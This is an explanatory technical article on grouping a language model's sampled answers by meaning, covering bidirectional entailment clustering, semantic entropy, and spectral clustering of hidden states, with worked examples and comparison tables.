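# Using a language model's hidden states to judge whether its sampled answers mean the same thing

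## Sampled answers, equivalent meanings and hidden states

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore produce many different strings in reply to one question. Researchers deliberately sample several answers because agreement among them suggests that the model's reply is reliable, while disagreement suggests that somebody should check it. Programs that search through chains of reasoning also sample several candidate steps at a time, and they waste computation when two candidates are the same step in different words.

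Both uses need semantic clustering, which means grouping sampled answers by meaning. Established methods use a separate model to compare the answers. Newer methods use hidden states, the vectors that the answering model already computed while writing. To judge whether these vectors can be used to cluster answers, we need a definition of "the same meaning" and a rough idea of how well the separate models detect it.

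Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, four as full sentences and two as the bare name. Three answers mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. A program that compares strings may count eight or nine different answers, while a person would count three.

### What counts as the same answer

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) treats two answers as equivalent when each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. It applies this test to answers in context. The word "Paris" asserts nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." Semantic equivalence in this field is therefore a relation between two answers to the same question, and two strings can be equivalent under one question but different under another. "Paris"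 and "Paris, France" are equivalent answers to the question about the capital. If the question is where somebody was born, "Paris, France" also rules out Paris, Texas, so a strict reader could treat the two answers as different.

Extra detail causes problems in real experiments too. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a Llama 2 model that was asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service and answered 1998 in one sample and 1 October 1998 in others. The paper's procedure grouped the year and the full date separately and so marked the model as uncertain, although the difference probably did not matter to anyone asking.

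A small edit can also change an answer's meaning. Changing one digit turns "1 October 1998" into "1 October 1988", which is wrong. In a medical example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

Answers that contain a negation are harder to group. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six answers to the question of which planet is third from the sun. One of them, "It is not Earth, it's Saturn", shares most of its words with "It is Earth" but belongs with "The answer is Saturn". An entailment-based method sorted the six answers into five groups instead of the correct three. According to *SINdex*, the longer Saturn answer entails the shorter one but not the reverse, because the shorter one doesn't deny that the planet is Earth. This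 is slightly odd, since only one planet can be third from the sun, and a judge that took the question fully into account would find entailment in both directions.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, prefer a narrower test of whether two answers give the same fact in reply to the question. Under this test, extra wording or a stray denial doesn't affect the result. The test doesn't settle the BSkyB case, because someone still has to decide whether the fact in question is a year or a day.

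For some tasks, a simple rule can decide whether two answers are equivalent. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) counts multiple-choice answers as equivalent if they pick the same option, and mathematical answers if their final values are equal, regardless of the reasoning. Open-ended answers leave more room for interpretation. *Calibrated?* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to group medical answers that share a core clinical idea, such as the same drug or drug class. It notes that several groupings may be valid, depending on the level of abstraction. Some of a judge's apparent errors can therefore be disagreements about how fine the groups should be.

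### Equivalence and similarity

In mathematics, an equivalence relation is reflexive (every answer is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A) and transitive (if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C). Together these properties guarantee that there is exactly one correct way to sort any set of answers into non-overlapping groups.

Many methods replace the yes-or-no relation with a similarity score and a cut-off. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), for example, uses a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns each answer into one vector meant to reflect its meaning, and groups answers whose mutual cosine similarity exceeds 0.75. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

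$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. Dividing it by the product of the vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Applying a cut-off to such a score gives a relation that is reflexive and symmetric but not always transitive. For example, three answers might have vectors that lie in a plane at 0, 35 and 70 degrees. Each neighbouring pair has a cosine similarity of 0.82, which passes the 0.75 threshold, but the outer pair scores only 0.34. If all members of a group must be mutually similar, the middle answer can go with either neighbour, and the software has to pick one. Raising the threshold does not prevent this, because for any value below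 1 there are three vectors that produce the same conflict.

### Bidirectional entailment clustering

The standard external method uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes two texts and classifies the first as entailing, contradicting or neutral towards the second. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a transformer already fine-tuned on a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. Their procedure, bidirectional entailment clustering, works as follows.

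1. The first sampled answer opens the first group.
2. The program takes the next answer and the first member of an existing group, and puts the question in front of both.
3. The NLI model classifies the pair in both orders. If both results are "entailment", the new answer joins that group.
4. Otherwise the program tries the next group. An answer that matches no group opens a new one.

The procedure is greedy, meaning that it assigns each answer to a group once and never moves it. The program compares a new answer with only one member of each group, which saves many comparisons, and it runs the classifier twice for each pair. If the six Canberra answers arrive first, then the three Sydney answers, then Melbourne, it compares 12 pairs and runs the classifier 24 times. In the worst case, when all *M* answers differ, it compares *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten answers, 190 for twenty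 and 4,950 for a hundred.

Kuhn and colleagues judge that comparing pairs of answers takes little compute relative to generating the answers, since fewer than twenty samples usually suffice. For larger sets, the growing number of pairs becomes a problem. A sentence encoder processes each answer once, after which comparing pairs takes only quick vector arithmetic. Abdaljalil and colleagues report a 60-fold speed-up for their encoder-based method with 200 answers.

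Farquhar and colleagues kept the procedure but mostly used a general-purpose language model, GPT-3.5, as the judge. They gave it the question and both answers and asked for one of the three NLI labels. For claims taken from biographies, they went back to DeBERTa. Because DeBERTa misses somewhat more true entailments, they loosened the test and counted two answers as matching if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

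The looser test would merge "1998" with "1 October 1998", which is the desired result in the BSkyB case. It would also merge "1998" with "3 March 1998", although the two full dates contradict each other. The grouping then depends on the order of the answers. If "1998" comes first, it represents its group and both full dates join it, but if "1 October 1998" comes first, "3 March 1998" starts a separate group.

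Strict entailment carries a milder form of the same risk, because classifiers sometimes accept pairs that are not quite equivalent. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their groups might depend on the order of comparison, but report that they saw no noticeable problem when they inspected the outputs. *VISTA* (2026) removes the dependence on order by comparing every pair. It links two answers if each entails the other, and treats each connected set of answers as a group. This forces equivalence to be transitive, so one mistaken link can merge two large groups. Abdaljalil and colleagues rejected a similar rule for their vectors because it can connect unrelated clusters. The greedy version is still used, for instance in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026).

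### Semantic entropy and the cost of a wrong group

Semantic entropy condenses the groups into one number. Call the context *x*: everything the model processed before the answer, including instructions, examples, the question and any earlier reasoning steps. Let *p*(*c* | *x*) be the probability that the model's answer falls in group *c*. Then

$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,\log p(c\mid x)$$

The value is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 when every answer has the same meaning and 2.30 when ten answers have ten different, equally likely meanings.

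One way to estimate *p*(*c* | *x*) is to add up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. The discrete version counts the answers in each group instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that they give nearly identical group probabilities on average. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how the answers are grouped.

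For the ten answers about Australia, the groups have 6, 3 and 1 members. The three terms of the sum are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the discrete semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. If the judge fails to match the two bare replies of "Canberra" with the four full sentences, the groups become 4, 2, 3 and 1. The entropy then rises to 1.28 nats, over 40 per cent higher, although the model's answers have not changed. If the judge instead puts all ten answers in one group, the entropy is 0 and the model looks certain.

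Wrongly splitting one meaning into two always raises discrete semantic entropy, and wrongly merging two meanings always lowers it. McCabe and colleagues show that an estimate from ten answers also tends to be too low, because the sample misses rare meanings. In a simple model where the second most common meaning is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, they expect ten answers to miss at least one meaning if there are more than four. They also note that an over-strict judge pushes the estimate up. The two errors can therefore cancel and produce a plausible value.

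Researchers usually test an uncertainty score by checking whether it is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the score ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two wrong answers have entropies of 0.90 and 0, and two right answers have entropies of 0.33 and 0, there are four wrong-right pairs. Two are in the correct order, one is a tie and one is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 2.5/4, or 0.63. It is below 1 because of the wrong answer with zero entropy. In that case the model repeats the same mistake in every sample, so better grouping would not expose it.

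AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, is closer to how someone would use the score. The evaluator withholds answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the accuracy of those that remain. In the example, accuracy is 0.50 with all four answers and 0.67 without the most uncertain one. It falls back to 0.50 without the two most uncertain, because the confident mistake is still included. Farquhar and colleagues, who call the measure AURAC, point out that it depends more than AUROC does on the model's initial accuracy.

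Entropy predicts wrong answers better when the answers are grouped by meaning. Across 30 combinations of model and task, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a separate outcome. The number of groups is also a useful predictor. Kuhn and colleagues tested a model with 30 billion parameters on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and found that it produced an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when it answered correctly and 3.89 when it did not. The count alone reached an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.83 for semantic entropy.

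### How closely external judges match people

Most researchers compare a method's grouping of answers with a human's by counting pairs of answers. Pairwise precision (*P*) is the share of pairs the method placed together that mean the same thing. Pairwise recall (*R*) is the share of pairs with the same meaning that the method placed together. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and is high only when both are high. Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs, whether placed together or apart, on which the method and the person agree.

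The ten answers about Australia form 45 pairs, of which 18 share a meaning. The two mistaken groupings then score as follows.

| Grouping | Precision | Recall | F1 | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra group split into 4 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| All ten answers merged | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Studies that report precision, recall and F1 often compute them for each question and then average the results, as *Efficient Latent Semantic Clustering for Scaling Test-Time Computation of LLMs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does. The average F1 may then differ from the harmonic mean of the average precision and average recall.

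Human checks suggest that NLI judges are usually right about short factual answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand for each of TriviaQA and CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given paragraph. Their classifier was right in 92.7 per cent of cases on TriviaQA and about 95 per cent on CoQA. Its accuracy fell to 61 per cent, on 100 cases, when they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes improbable tokens much more common. Many of the answers sampled at that temperature were nonsense, so there was often no meaning to compare.

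More recent audits found roughly similar accuracy. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) checked the groups for 100 questions from Natural Questions, with ten answers each, first with Claude 4.5 as a judge and then by hand. It reports 94 per cent accuracy. Most of the errors involved refusals, where several long-winded ways of saying "I don't know" were put in separate groups. *Anchor and Check* (2026) looked only at merges by a small NLI model and judged 8 per cent of 200 merged pairs clearly wrong. It also found that replacing plain string matching with this model lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points on two short-answer tasks, for every method that relies on agreement between answers. The audit does not establish that the bad merges caused the drop, but string matching may work better than an imperfect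 judge of meaning when answers are only a word or two long.

McCabe and colleagues ran a harder test, using questions like "Name a continent on Earth" that each have several correct answers. They generated the questions with GPT-4-turbo and kept 131 after a person removed duplicates and questions with only one correct answer. For each question they sampled 100 answers from GPT-4o-mini and had one person sort them by meaning. They then compared bidirectional entailment clustering with clustering a sentence encoder's vectors using DBSCAN, an algorithm that links points within a chosen radius of each other. Besides pairwise agreement, they report normalized mutual information, which measures how far one grouping determines the other, from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones. These are the results for questions on which the person found more than one meaning.

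| Judge | Pairwise agreement | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NLI model, without the question | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Sentence encoder, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Sentence encoder, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Sentence encoder, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

The encoder nearly matches the entailment judges when the radius is well chosen but does far worse when it is not, and in ordinary use there are no human labels to guide the choice. Even the top scores leave room for substantial error. Splitting the Canberra group also gave a pairwise agreement of 0.82, yet it raised the entropy from 0.90 to 1.28.

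The scores in the table depend on one annotator's judgments. *Evaluation of Semantic Clusters*, an early study that compared automatic groupings of nouns from a veterinary manual with those of three experts, warns that scores can vary considerably between experts, though comparisons of methods against the same expert remain useful. The table's ranking therefore deserves more trust than its absolute scores. It does at least show that external judges can be outperformed. Hoche and colleagues add that NLI models tend to separate correct answers of very different lengths, while sentence encoders give high similarity to contradictory answers on the same topic.

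### What a hidden state is

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. The model first converts token number *i* into a vector, *h*<sup>*i*,0</sup>. Each layer then computes a new vector from the one below. Lee and colleagues write this as

$$h^{i,\ell}=\text{TransformerBlock}^{(\ell)}\left(h^{i,\ell-1}\right)$$

where ℓ is the number of the layer. The notation leaves out one thing that matters here: through a mechanism called attention, each layer also draws on the vectors of all earlier tokens. The vector *h*<sup>*i*,ℓ</sup> is the hidden state of token *i* at layer ℓ, and in a large model it has several thousand entries. After the last layer the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. An answer of ten tokens from a model with 32 layers thus leaves behind 320 hidden states, which the software normally discards.

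Because attention covers all the preceding context, the hidden state at the last token of an answer can carry information about the question and the instructions as well as every word of the answer. Whether two answers are equivalent depends on the question. An external judge has to be given the question and use it properly, whereas the hidden state was computed with the question already in context. Obtaining the vectors also takes almost no extra computation with white-box access, meaning the ability to read the model's internal activations as well as its text.

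Latent Semantic Clustering, the method of Lee and colleagues, represents the whole answer with this final-token state, taken from one intermediate layer. Hoche and colleagues divide all such methods into an operator, which compares two answers, and an aggregator, which turns the comparisons into a score. In these terms, comparing hidden states is a new operator, and semantic entropy can still be the aggregator.

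Hidden states may also be a poor guide to whether two answers mean the same thing. The model is trained to predict the next token, which doesn't require two paraphrases to end in similar vectors, or "1998" and "1988" to end in different ones. Cosine similarity between hidden states also isn't guaranteed to be transitive, so a method needs a further rule to turn pairwise scores into groups.

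## How hidden states are turned into groups of answers

Latent Semantic Clustering groups answers by applying spectral clustering to their pairwise cosine similarities. Spectral clustering is a family of algorithms that treat the answers as nodes in a network and group them using the eigenvectors of a matrix. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, by a factor called its eigenvalue.

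### The procedure

The method of Lee and colleagues needs a prompt, a model and one preset number, the threshold τ. It works as follows.

1. While the model writes *N* answers, the software saves one vector for each: the hidden state of the last generated token at a fixed intermediate layer.
2. The program computes the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors and enters the results in an *N* × *N* matrix *A*. The diagonal entries are 1, because each vector points the same way as itself.
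3. It adds up each row of *A*. The total for answer *m* is its degree, *d*<sub>*m*</sub>, and a diagonal matrix *D* holds all the degrees. From these the program computes the symmetric normalized Laplacian:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

4. It finds the *N* eigenvalues of *L* and counts those below τ. The count, *k*, is the number of groups.
5. It takes the eigenvectors that belong to the *k* smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per answer, so together they give every answer *k* coordinates. The program then runs k-means on these coordinates. K-means places *k* centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

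The threshold sets the number of groups, and k-means assigns each answer to one of them. Lee and colleagues put the extra storage at only about 0.00006 gigabytes for one set of candidate reasoning steps, which matches four vectors of 4,096 numbers at four bytes each.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) introduced the Laplacian to this field in *Generating with Confidence*, building it from an NLI model's scores. They wanted a method for models whose activations outsiders can't read, so they had pairwise similarities but no vectors. Spectral clustering suited them because it needs only the similarities. Lee and colleagues have the vectors, so they could have used almost any clustering algorithm.

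Their description also omits the step of rescaling each point's coordinates to length 1 before k-means. The standard algorithm for this Laplacian includes that step because, as von Luxburg (2007) explains in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, the entries of the Laplacian's eigenvectors depend on the degrees as well as on the groups. The omission probably matters little here, since the degrees are nearly equal when all the cosines are high.

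### Why small eigenvalues count groups

The counting rule relies on a theorem about graphs, which states that if no entry of *A* is negative, the number of eigenvalues of *L* equal to 0 is the number of connected components. Two answers are linked in the graph if their entry in *A* is positive. A connected component is a set of answers that can reach each other along links and have no links to answers outside the set.

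The proof uses an identity that holds for any vector *f* with one entry per answer:

$$f^{\top} L f = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{m,n} a_{m,n}\left(\frac{f_m}{\sqrt{d_m}}-\frac{f_n}{\sqrt{d_n}}\right)^2$$

If *f* is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, the left side is 0. No term on the right can be negative, so each must also be 0. The ratio *f*<sub>*m*</sub>/√*d*<sub>*m*</sub> is therefore the same for any two linked answers, which makes it constant within a component, though it can differ between components. With *k* components, there are *k* independent ways to choose the values, so there are *k* eigenvalues of 0. The eigenvectors can also be used to identify the members of each component, since those members share the same ratio.

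If equivalence were judged perfectly, *A* would contain only ones and zeros, and the theorem would give the exact number of meanings. But cosines between hidden states are hardly ever 0. If every pair has a positive similarity, every answer is linked to every other, so there is one component and *L* has a single eigenvalue of 0 no matter how many meanings the answers have. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, as Lin and colleagues did before them, and rely instead on the looser idea that eigenvalues stay small when the links between groups are weak.

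Perturbation theory, the study of how eigenvalues move when a matrix changes slightly, supports the looser idea only if the links between groups are weak. Von Luxburg warns that linking every pair is useful only with a similarity function that picks out close neighbours, such as one that falls almost to 0 for points further away. Cosine similarity between hidden states doesn't behave like that. Across 1,000 pairs of contradictory answers with a shared ending, like "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital.", Hoche and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.87 between the language model's internal representations of the two answers. In *Right Makes Might* (2026), last-layer cosines between ten sampled solutions to the same maths problem bunch up near 1.0 just before Qwen3-4B writes the final answer. Lee and colleagues read an intermediate layer, where the values may be lower,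 but a method of this kind has to work even when answers with different meanings have highly similar hidden states.

### A worked example with four answers

Suppose a model gives four answers, two with one meaning and two with another. The cosine is 0.95 within each pair and *b* between answers from different pairs:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.95&b&b\\0.95&1&b&b\\b&b&1&0.95\\b&b&0.95&1\end{pmatrix}$$

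Every row adds up to 1.95 + 2*b*, so all four answers have the same degree. The eigenvectors follow from the symmetry of the matrix:

- (1, 1, 1, 1) has the eigenvalue 0, as in every connected graph.
- (1, 1, −1, −1) separates the two meanings. Its eigenvalue is 1 − (1.95 − 2*b*)/(1.95 + 2*b*).
- (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) each separate two paraphrases. Their eigenvalue is 1 − 0.05/(1.95 + 2*b*).

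If *b* is 0.6, the degree is 3.15. The eigenvalue for the two meanings is 1 − 0.75/3.15, or 0.762, and the one for the paraphrases is 1 − 0.05/3.15, or 0.984. Any threshold between these values gives two groups, which k-means easily separates because both members of a pair have identical coordinates. A lower threshold merges all four answers, and a higher one puts each in its own group.

If *b* is 0.9, the degree is 3.75 and the eigenvalues become 1 − 0.15/3.75, or 0.960, and 1 − 0.05/3.75, or 0.987. The threshold now has to fall within a range of 0.027, compared with 0.222 before. For two pairs with cosine *w* within them, the width of this range is

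$$\frac{2(w-b)}{1+w+2b}$$

so it shrinks to nothing as the similarity between meanings approaches the similarity within them.

When all the answers are very similar, the eigenvalues other than 0 are close to 1. The eigenvalues add up to *N* minus the sum of 1/*d*<sub>*m*</sub> over all answers, and each degree *d*<sub>*m*</sub> is close to *N*, so the *N* − 1 eigenvalues other than 0 must average close to 1. Differences in meaning then show up only in the second or third decimal place.

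A narrow range would be harmless if it covered the same values for every question. The next table adds two cases where all four answers paraphrase each other.

| Four answers | Eigenvalues other than 0 | Thresholds that give the right number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two meanings, cosine 0.6 between them | 0.762, 0.984, 0.984 | 0.762 to 0.984 |
| Two meanings, cosine 0.9 between them | 0.960, 0.987, 0.987 | 0.960 to 0.987 |
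| One meaning, all cosines 0.95 | 0.987, 0.987, 0.987 | up to 0.987 |
| One meaning, all cosines 0.85 | 0.958, 0.958, 0.958 | up to 0.958 |

No single threshold works for every row. To separate two meanings with a cosine of 0.9 between them, τ has to exceed 0.960. The same τ splits four paraphrases with pairwise similarities of 0.85 into four groups at once, because their three eigenvalues are equal. Their discrete semantic entropy then rises from 0 to 1.39 nats, the maximum for four answers. A single threshold can work well only if the similarities between paraphrases, and those between different meanings, stay roughly the same from one question to the next.

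Groups are also harder to count when their sizes are unequal, because a meaning that appears only once has a weaker effect on the eigenvalues. Suppose the ten answers about the capital of Australia (six for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne) again have cosines of 0.95 within a meaning and 0.6 between meanings. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.806 and 0.923, followed by seven just above 0.99. A threshold of 0.9 correctly separates the two pairs in the first row of the table, but here it finds only two groups, because the third eigenvalue is above it. K-means then puts Melbourne with Sydney, and the discrete semantic entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.67 nats.

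In-between answers are a problem for spectral clustering too. Three answers whose vectors lie at 0, 35 and 70 degrees give the eigenvalues 0, 0.696 and 1. If τ is between 0.696 and 1, the method makes two groups, but the middle answer is equally far from both neighbours. Its group then depends on the starting centres k-means uses, much as the result of a greedy method can depend on the order of the answers.

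### Choosing the threshold

Lee and colleagues choose τ by measuring performance on 100 validation examples for each task. They do not report the chosen values or how the results change with τ.

They describe their use of hidden states as needing no "additional training or supervision". This is true in that no model's weights change and nobody has to label pairs of answers as equivalent. But measuring how well an uncertainty score performs requires knowing which of the model's answers are correct, so a new task needs a small set of questions with known answers. Lin and colleagues' eigenvalue baselines also had their cut-offs tuned on validation data. Bidirectional entailment clustering has no cut-off to tune, so a comparison with it slightly favours the new method.

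With only one hundred examples, thresholds with similar scores are hard to tell apart. If half the answers are right, an AUROC of about 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, and only part of that error cancels when the thresholds are tested on the same questions. The threshold that best predicts errors also may not be the one that groups answers most accurately. Some wrong merges could improve error prediction, for example by joining answers that differ only in unimportant detail.

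The best distance threshold for grouping answers can vary between models. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) cluster vectors from a sentence encoder and reject any grouping in which a group's members lie too far, on average, from its most central answer. They tuned the maximum distance separately for each combination of model and dataset. The tuned distances averaged 0.11 for Falcon-7B-Instruct and 0.23 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, although the encoder was the same. With hidden states, the vectors also come from a different model each time, so there is even less reason to expect one threshold to transfer.

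A threshold tuned for NLI scores won't transfer to hidden states either. For one of their measures, Lin and colleagues used 1,000 calibration questions to choose an eigenvalue cut-off from six values between 0.4 and 0.9. None of the six would separate the two pairs whose cosine is 0.9, because the relevant eigenvalue is 0.960, above all of them. NLI scores can fall close to 0 for unrelated answers, which produces more small eigenvalues to count.

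Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, see this as a weakness of the whole field. They argue that most uncertainty methods for language models amount to unsupervised clustering, and that the data alone can't show which setting is correct. In a test with Qwen2.5-32B, they compared the tenth of questions that semantic entropy ranked as most uncertain with the tenth that Lin and colleagues' eigenvalue score picked out. Of all the questions on either list, only 13 per cent were on both, so two reasonable ways of measuring spread in meaning can flag largely different questions. Because the test compared whole methods, it doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from a threshold.

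### Could the method do without a fixed threshold?

The usual alternative is the eigengap heuristic, which puts the cut at the largest jump between neighbouring eigenvalues. *Robust Subspace Clustering via Thresholding* (2013) uses it precisely because small positive weights between groups can join components that ought to be separate. With the eigenvalues in ascending order, the estimated number of groups is

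$$\hat{k}=\arg\max_{i}\,(\lambda_{i+1}-\lambda_i)$$

For the two pairs with *b* = 0.6, the jump from 0 to 0.762 is much larger than the jump from 0.762 to 0.984, so the heuristic finds one group. It finds two groups only when *b* is below about 0.32, so weights of 0.6 or 0.9 are far too large. A tuned threshold is the better choice with raw cosines.

Another option is to apply a Gaussian function to the similarities before computing the Laplacian, so that they fall off quickly with distance. For vectors scaled to length 1, this turns a cosine *c* into exp(−(1 − *c*)/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the similarity fades. If σ² is 0.05, cosines of 0.95 and 0.9 become 0.37 and 0.14. The two pairs then have eigenvalues of 0.330 and 0.614 instead of 0.960 and 0.987, which makes the range of good thresholds about ten times as wide. However, σ is one more number to tune, and different questions still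 need different thresholds. Any threshold that separates these two pairs splits four paraphrases with a mutual cosine of 0.85 into four groups.

Von Luxburg recommends starting with a graph that links each point only to its nearest neighbours. If each answer links only to the one most similar to it, the two pairs separate, with two eigenvalues of exactly 0 even when *b* is 0.9. But every answer then has at least one link, so a lone answer like Melbourne can never form its own group. This is a serious drawback for sets of four or ten answers, in which a meaning often appears only once.

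One could also delete every link whose cosine similarity is below a threshold and treat the remaining links as equal. The theorem would then apply exactly, but the eigenvectors would be unnecessary because a program can find connected components directly. *VISTA* applies the same rule to entailment judgments, with the same risk of large mistaken merges.

### Other clustering algorithms on the same hidden states

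Lee and colleagues also gave the hidden states of Llama 3 8B to three other algorithms. They used short sub-questions that the model had proposed for school maths problems, and a larger model labelled which sub-questions were equivalent.

| Algorithm | Precision | Recall | F1 | How the settings were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.887 | 0.723 | 0.739 | Elbow method |
| Agglomerative clustering | 0.931 | 0.884 | 0.866 | Best F1 in a search |
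| DBSCAN | 0.838 | 0.966 | 0.868 | Best F1 in a search |
| Spectral clustering | 0.883 | 0.937 | 0.879 | Eigenvalue threshold τ |

K-means does much worse than the other methods because of how its number of groups was chosen. The result is little evidence about k-means itself, which is also the last step of the spectral method. The number was chosen with the elbow method, which runs k-means with more and more groups and stops when adding another no longer makes the clusters much tighter. With only a handful of answers, there are very few values to compare, so the stopping point is hard to locate. The low recall shows that k-means often separated sub-questions with the same meaning, which happens when the number of groups is too high.

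Raveendran and colleagues have a related problem with k-medoids, a variant of k-means in which each centre is an actual answer. Their program tries two to ten groups and compares how compact and well separated the groups are each time. Separation is undefined for a single group, so the program returns one group only if all the vectors are virtually identical. Ten differently worded answers with the same meaning would therefore be split into at least two groups. Counting eigenvalues below a threshold avoids this problem because the count can be one.

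Agglomerative clustering starts with every answer in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups until the distance between them exceeds a cut-off. A lower cut-off requires answers to be more similar to share a group. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) applies this method to embeddings of sampled answers. It then gives each answer partial membership in several groups, so an answer between two meanings counts towards both. This treats the answer at 35 degrees more naturally than leaving its group to chance.

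DBSCAN can join distant answers through a chain of intermediate ones, each within DBSCAN's radius of the next. That may be why it has the highest recall and the lowest precision in the table. The user has to set the radius in advance, as with τ.

The three tuned algorithms have F1 scores within 0.013 of each other. Spectral clustering scores highest, and the comparison may understate its lead because Lee and colleagues report the best results they could find for DBSCAN and agglomerative clustering. Still, a lead of 0.011 on one dataset and one model is too small to show that spectral clustering is better in general. The quality of the grouping seems to depend mostly on the hidden states and a well-chosen cut-off, whichever algorithm is used.

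For some uses, the balance between precision and recall matters more than F1. In a search through reasoning steps, wrongly merging two steps can discard a promising one, while wrongly splitting them only wastes some computation. Agglomerative clustering, which has the highest precision, could therefore be safer for such a search, even though its F1 is slightly lower. Both errors distort semantic entropy, so there is no equally clear reason to prefer precision when estimating it.

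All four algorithms use the same vectors, and none can correct them if they reflect wording more than meaning. *KA2L* (2026) uses final-token states for another purpose but groups answers with an NLI model, on the grounds that hidden states mix meaning with syntax, word order and length. The F1 scores of almost 0.9 suggest that hidden states can still work for short sub-questions despite this mixing. However, those sub-questions are similar in length and grammar, so they are easier to group than answers that range from a single name to a full paragraph.

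## How well the groups match judged meaning, and what the prompt contributes

The F1 score of 0.879 for spectral clustering comes from a larger test, in which Lee and colleagues compared hidden states with several external judges on the same sub-questions. The test scores the groups directly, regardless of how they are used later. Lee and colleagues ran every external judge twice, with and without the text of the maths problem, which gives some idea of how much the prompt contributes.

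### The test on maths sub-questions

The problems come from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths word problems. Lee and colleagues had Llama3-8B-Instruct break each problem into smaller questions and collected the alternatives it proposed for the first step. In their reasoning experiments, the model proposes four per step. They then had a larger model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, label whether pairs of these sub-questions had the same meaning, with the problem and three worked examples in its prompt. In one worked example, a question about how much ice cream somebody eats in 60 days matches a question about the total she eats, because the problem covers only those 60 days. Two sub-questions therefore count as equivalent if they ask for the same quantity in that problem.

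In one problem, Shannon eats two madeleine cookies a night and wants to bake enough for 30 days. Three of the model's four sub-questions are about how many cookies she eats "in one day" or "each night", with two using "each night" and one of those using "she" in place of her name. The answer to all three is 2. The fourth is about how many cookies she will eat in 30 days, and its answer is 60.

"In one day" and "each night" mean the same here only because the problem mentions no other cookies. If Shannon also had one at breakfast, the two questions would have different answers. "She" means Shannon only because of the problem, too. Without the problem, the NLI model put all four sub-questions in separate groups, even the two that differ only in "she" and "Shannon". With the problem included, it still grouped them wrongly. Latent Semantic Clustering put the three equivalent sub-questions together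 and the 30-day sub-question in its own group.

These are the average scores over all the problems. The NLI model's groups come from bidirectional entailment clustering, and the groups in the other rows come from spectral clustering.

| Judge | Problem included | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time (s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model (DeBERTa-large) | No | 0.956 | 0.387 | 0.437 | 0.130 | 1.5 |
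| | Yes | 0.623 | 0.944 | 0.690 | 0.145 | 1.5 |
| Sentence encoder (MiniLM) | No | 0.741 | 0.807 | 0.706 | 0.023 | 0.1 |
| | Yes | 0.660 | 0.882 | 0.689 | 0.022 | 0.1 |
| Sentence encoder (mpnet) | No | 0.704 | 0.870 | 0.720 | 0.037 | 0.5 |
| | Yes | 0.665 | 0.910 | 0.708 | 0.036 | 0.5 |
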